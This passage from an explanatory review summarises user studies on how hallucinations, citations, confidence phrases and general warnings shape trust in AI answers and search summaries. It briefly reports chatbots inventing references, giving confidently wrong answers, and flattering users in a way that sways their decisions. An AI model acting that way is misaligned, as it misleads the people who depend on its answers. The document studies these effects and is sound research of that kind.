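The 49% includes people with different attitudes. One participant had been "very skeptical from the beginning", so there was little trust to lose. Only 68% of the users said they had ever come across a hallucination, so if the percentages cover all 187 users, some people's trust may have stayed the same because they had never noticed an error. The survey itself also lowered at least one participant's trust. After it showed an example of a hallucination, the participant wrote that "now every answer AI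 has ever given me makes me feel insecure".

Some participants trusted the same system more for some purposes than for others. One trusted ChatGPT completely "if it's ok to be wrong" but only 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. Ryser and colleagues call this calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. They didn't compare participants' trust with the accuracy of the answers they received, so the survey can't show whether the trust was calibrated. They also recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and email, so the percentages are weak evidence about the wider public.

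Experiments can measure trust without relying on people's memory of it. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), participants placed small bets on an AI system's answers. Seeing the system give confidently wrong answers made people more cautious but no better at judging which answers to believe. They bet an average of 5 cents, and 78% of their bets were correct, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a control group.

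An error can lower trust in this way only if someone notices it. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators became worse at recognising errors as answers became more plausible and fluent. If that holds for search, convincing mistakes will lower users' trust less than obvious ones.

### Whether the type of error matters

The best evidence comes from *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), an experiment about apologies. It showed 162 people three conversations between a chatbot and a user called Alice, each with a different kind of error. The factual error was a wrong reservation time, which the chatbot gave because it had overlooked a time zone. The hallucination was a citation of a mindfulness paper that did not exist. The biased answer suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, who liked problem-solving and was interested in engineering. Each time, Alice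 pointed out the problem, and the chatbot apologised and corrected itself.

Participants were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the factual error than after the hallucination (p = 0.0016) or the biased answer (p < 0.05). The difference between the hallucination and the biased answer could easily be due to chance. When participants were asked whether they would be angry or stop using the chatbot, their scores did not differ significantly between the three errors. The averages on a seven-point scale were 3.69 for the hallucination, 3.43 for the factual error and 3.27 for the biased answer.

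The researchers used only one conversation for each type of error, so the result does not establish that people forgive a wrong fact more readily than an invented one. The difference could come from the topics, which were time zones and research papers. A time-zone mix-up is familiar and easy to explain, and about 12% of the comments on it blamed the user's input or behaviour. A factual error about a medicine might have damaged trust far more than a fake reference about mindfulness. To separate the effect of the error type from that of the topic, researchers would need several examples of each type with similar consequences.

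The apologies are also relevant to the complaint that technical language excuses companies, since explaining how an error happened can evidently help to restore trust or sound like an excuse, depending on the error. Participants generally preferred an apology that explained the mistake, but not in the biased conversation, where the chatbot blamed stereotypes in its training data and some participants thought it was trying to shift the blame. For the invented reference, the chatbot explained that it wrote from patterns in its training data "without real-time verification", and participants had no clear favourite among the types of apology.

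### Whether the name alone matters

None of these studies tests whether the word "hallucination" itself affects trust. Ashktorab and colleagues showed people different mistakes in conversations that did not call any of them a hallucination. To test the name's effect, researchers would have to show everyone the same wrong answer, call it a "hallucination" for one group and an "error" or "fabrication" for others, and compare how much each group trusted the system and blamed its maker. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind.

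The closest studies vary something broader than the name for an error. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compares anthropomorphic and plain descriptions of AI, which differ by more than one word. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) varied a label for the source of an answer, not for a mistake. It showed people text from Google's AI summaries and told one group that AI had created it and another that it had not. The second group trusted the same words only 0.04 points more on a seven-point scale, a difference that did not hold up in one of the researchers' statistical checks. That group was clearly more willing to share the text with a friend, by 0.14 points. The layout also differed, because the second group saw the text as an ordinary search extract.

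If telling people that a machine wrote the whole answer changes their trust so little, changing the name for its errors may not change it much either. Petersen and Almor's result suggests that the name could still affect blame. The claim that "hallucination" protects companies in the public's eyes is a reasonable hypothesis that has not yet been tested directly.

### Citations that people trust and rarely open

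There is much more evidence about links, but the studies measure different things. A June 2026 review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separates three steps that researchers often treat as one. Someone who reads that corn gluten meal kills established weeds might doubt the claim (skepticism), open the linked page to check it (verification), and decide whether to buy the product (reliance). One step need not lead to the next, since a person can doubt the advice and still follow it, or check it and miss the mistake. Nearly all the studies in the review measured reliance, but few measured skepticism directly.

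Li and Aral measured stated trust by having 4,927 US participants each rate nine answers, collected in January 2024 from the product that became AI Overviews. Adding the original reference links raised trust by 0.09 points out of seven. When Li and Aral replaced one link in some of the answers with a broken or irrelevant one, trust fell by only 0.02 points, which could be due to chance. People who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each answer but showed no sign of noticing the bad links.

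Li and Aral conclude that links increase trust even when they are invalid. This conclusion goes slightly beyond what they tested, because each altered answer had only one bad link and usually kept some good ones. But one unaltered answer supports it well. Google's summary for a question about government policy to fight inflation included measures for fighting deflation, the opposite problem, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". The links significantly raised trust in that answer too.

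*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 303 participants asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some saw one or five relevant ones, and some saw citations taken at random from other people's questions. Relevant citations raised the rating by 0.39 points, and five did no better than one. With random citations, the rating was 0.27 points lower than with relevant ones, but still about 0.13 points higher than with no citations.

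The claim in the paper's summary that the increase in trust held "even when the citations were random" is too strong, because Ding and colleagues do not report a test of whether the remaining 0.13 increase differs from zero. Their regression also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all the results look more certain than they are. The safer conclusion is that irrelevant citations reduce users' trust in a system, but perhaps not below what it would be with no citations.

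Participants checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8%. Even that overstates how often they verified answers, since a "check" meant holding the mouse over a citation number to see the web address, not reading the page. Answers that people checked got lower ratings, but it's unclear from the study whether checking lowered their trust or they were more likely to check answers they already doubted.

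### More trust and better-placed trust

Trusting an answer more is good only if the answer is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) controlled whether the answers were right so they could test whether people's trust was warranted. They gave 308 people hard yes-or-no and either-or questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, and an answer to each from a fictional AI called Theta. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither. The sources were real and relevant.

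| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The first row is negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which made the wrong answers seem more plausible. Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made people agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones, so their trust was better placed.

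The improvement was modest, and people with sources still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. They also felt more confident in their final answers than people who had no sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and 45 clicked on sources in all four tasks that offered them.

Whether users open the links helps explain why the studies differ. Users who don't open a link can only take its presence as a sign of quality, so a bad link raises their trust almost as much as a good one, while those who open a good link may discover that the answer is wrong. Links in AI search therefore help most when they lead to pages that could reveal the mistake. Kim and colleagues used mostly accurate sources, so their result doesn't show that links would help in a data void, where the linked page may contain the same falsehood as the answer.

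People also caught some errors without leaving the page. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil gave the country's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which is about half, not two-thirds. When a wrong explanation contradicted itself like this, 69.7% of people agreed with it, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. A system that writes more coherently could therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch.

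### Confidence markers

Phrases such as "I am sure" increase users' trust, according to *Plausibility as Failure*. These phrases would be useful if systems used them only in correct answers, but most of the wrong answers Sadi and colleagues collected had no hedge. Blanchard and colleagues describe a more promising approach by Steyvers and colleagues, who matched the confidence expressed in a model's explanations to its internal confidence. This narrowed the gap between how accurate people thought the model was and how accurate it was.

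Li and Aral highlighted claims in green if a reference supported them and in orange if they found conflicting evidence online. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, more than links had raised it, and trust was lower still when people saw only orange. Li and Aral present this as a drawback of showing uncertainty, but it may be sensible to trust an answer less after learning that other sources contradict it. The study measured trust in the whole answer, so it can't show whether readers doubted the orange claims and kept believing the green ones.

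### General warnings

Companies most often rely on a general warning, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". Blanchard and colleagues found that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students who saw that warning followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as much as those who did not. Spearing and colleagues reduced people's general trust in AI as a source, but its particular false claims still influenced those people.

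The same gap between attitude and behaviour appears in research on chatbots that flatter their users. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), detailed labels changed how people saw the chatbot, but no label made them less susceptible to its advice. The paper suggests that people may accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. It leaves open whether warnings about factual errors fail for the same reasons.

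Repeating the same disclaimer may also be a problem. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) notes that a standard disclaimer often appears beside many types of response. Such a disclaimer can't help a reader decide which responses to check. Li and Aral also tested a longer notice, based on Google's account of its AI summaries, which said that the design reduced hallucinations but that misinterpretation and bias remained. The notice had no effect on trust on average, but it made people without a college degree more willing to share the answers. Some courts have given warnings legal weight, but that doesn't show that readers act on them.

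A warning that works can still do harm if it makes people doubt every answer equally. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 90 of them right, and users accept 95% of them. If a warning cuts this to 85% for right and wrong answers alike, users avoid one wrong answer but reject nine more right ones. The review describes a 400-person experiment by Bo and colleagues in which something similar happened. A standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its conclusion each reduced reliance on wrong answers in at least some versions, but they generally did not make people better at deciding which answers to accept.

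Specific warnings seem to work better than general ones. Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI system tended to fail, which improved their detection of errors and their reliance on the system in three kinds of task. An AI Overview could similarly include a warning that it often confuses companies with similar names, or mark a sentence that the reader should check, such as one about dogs and weedkiller. But Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared high-risk and low-risk topics in the same experiment, so nobody yet knows whether people would check a medical answer more carefully than one about mowing.
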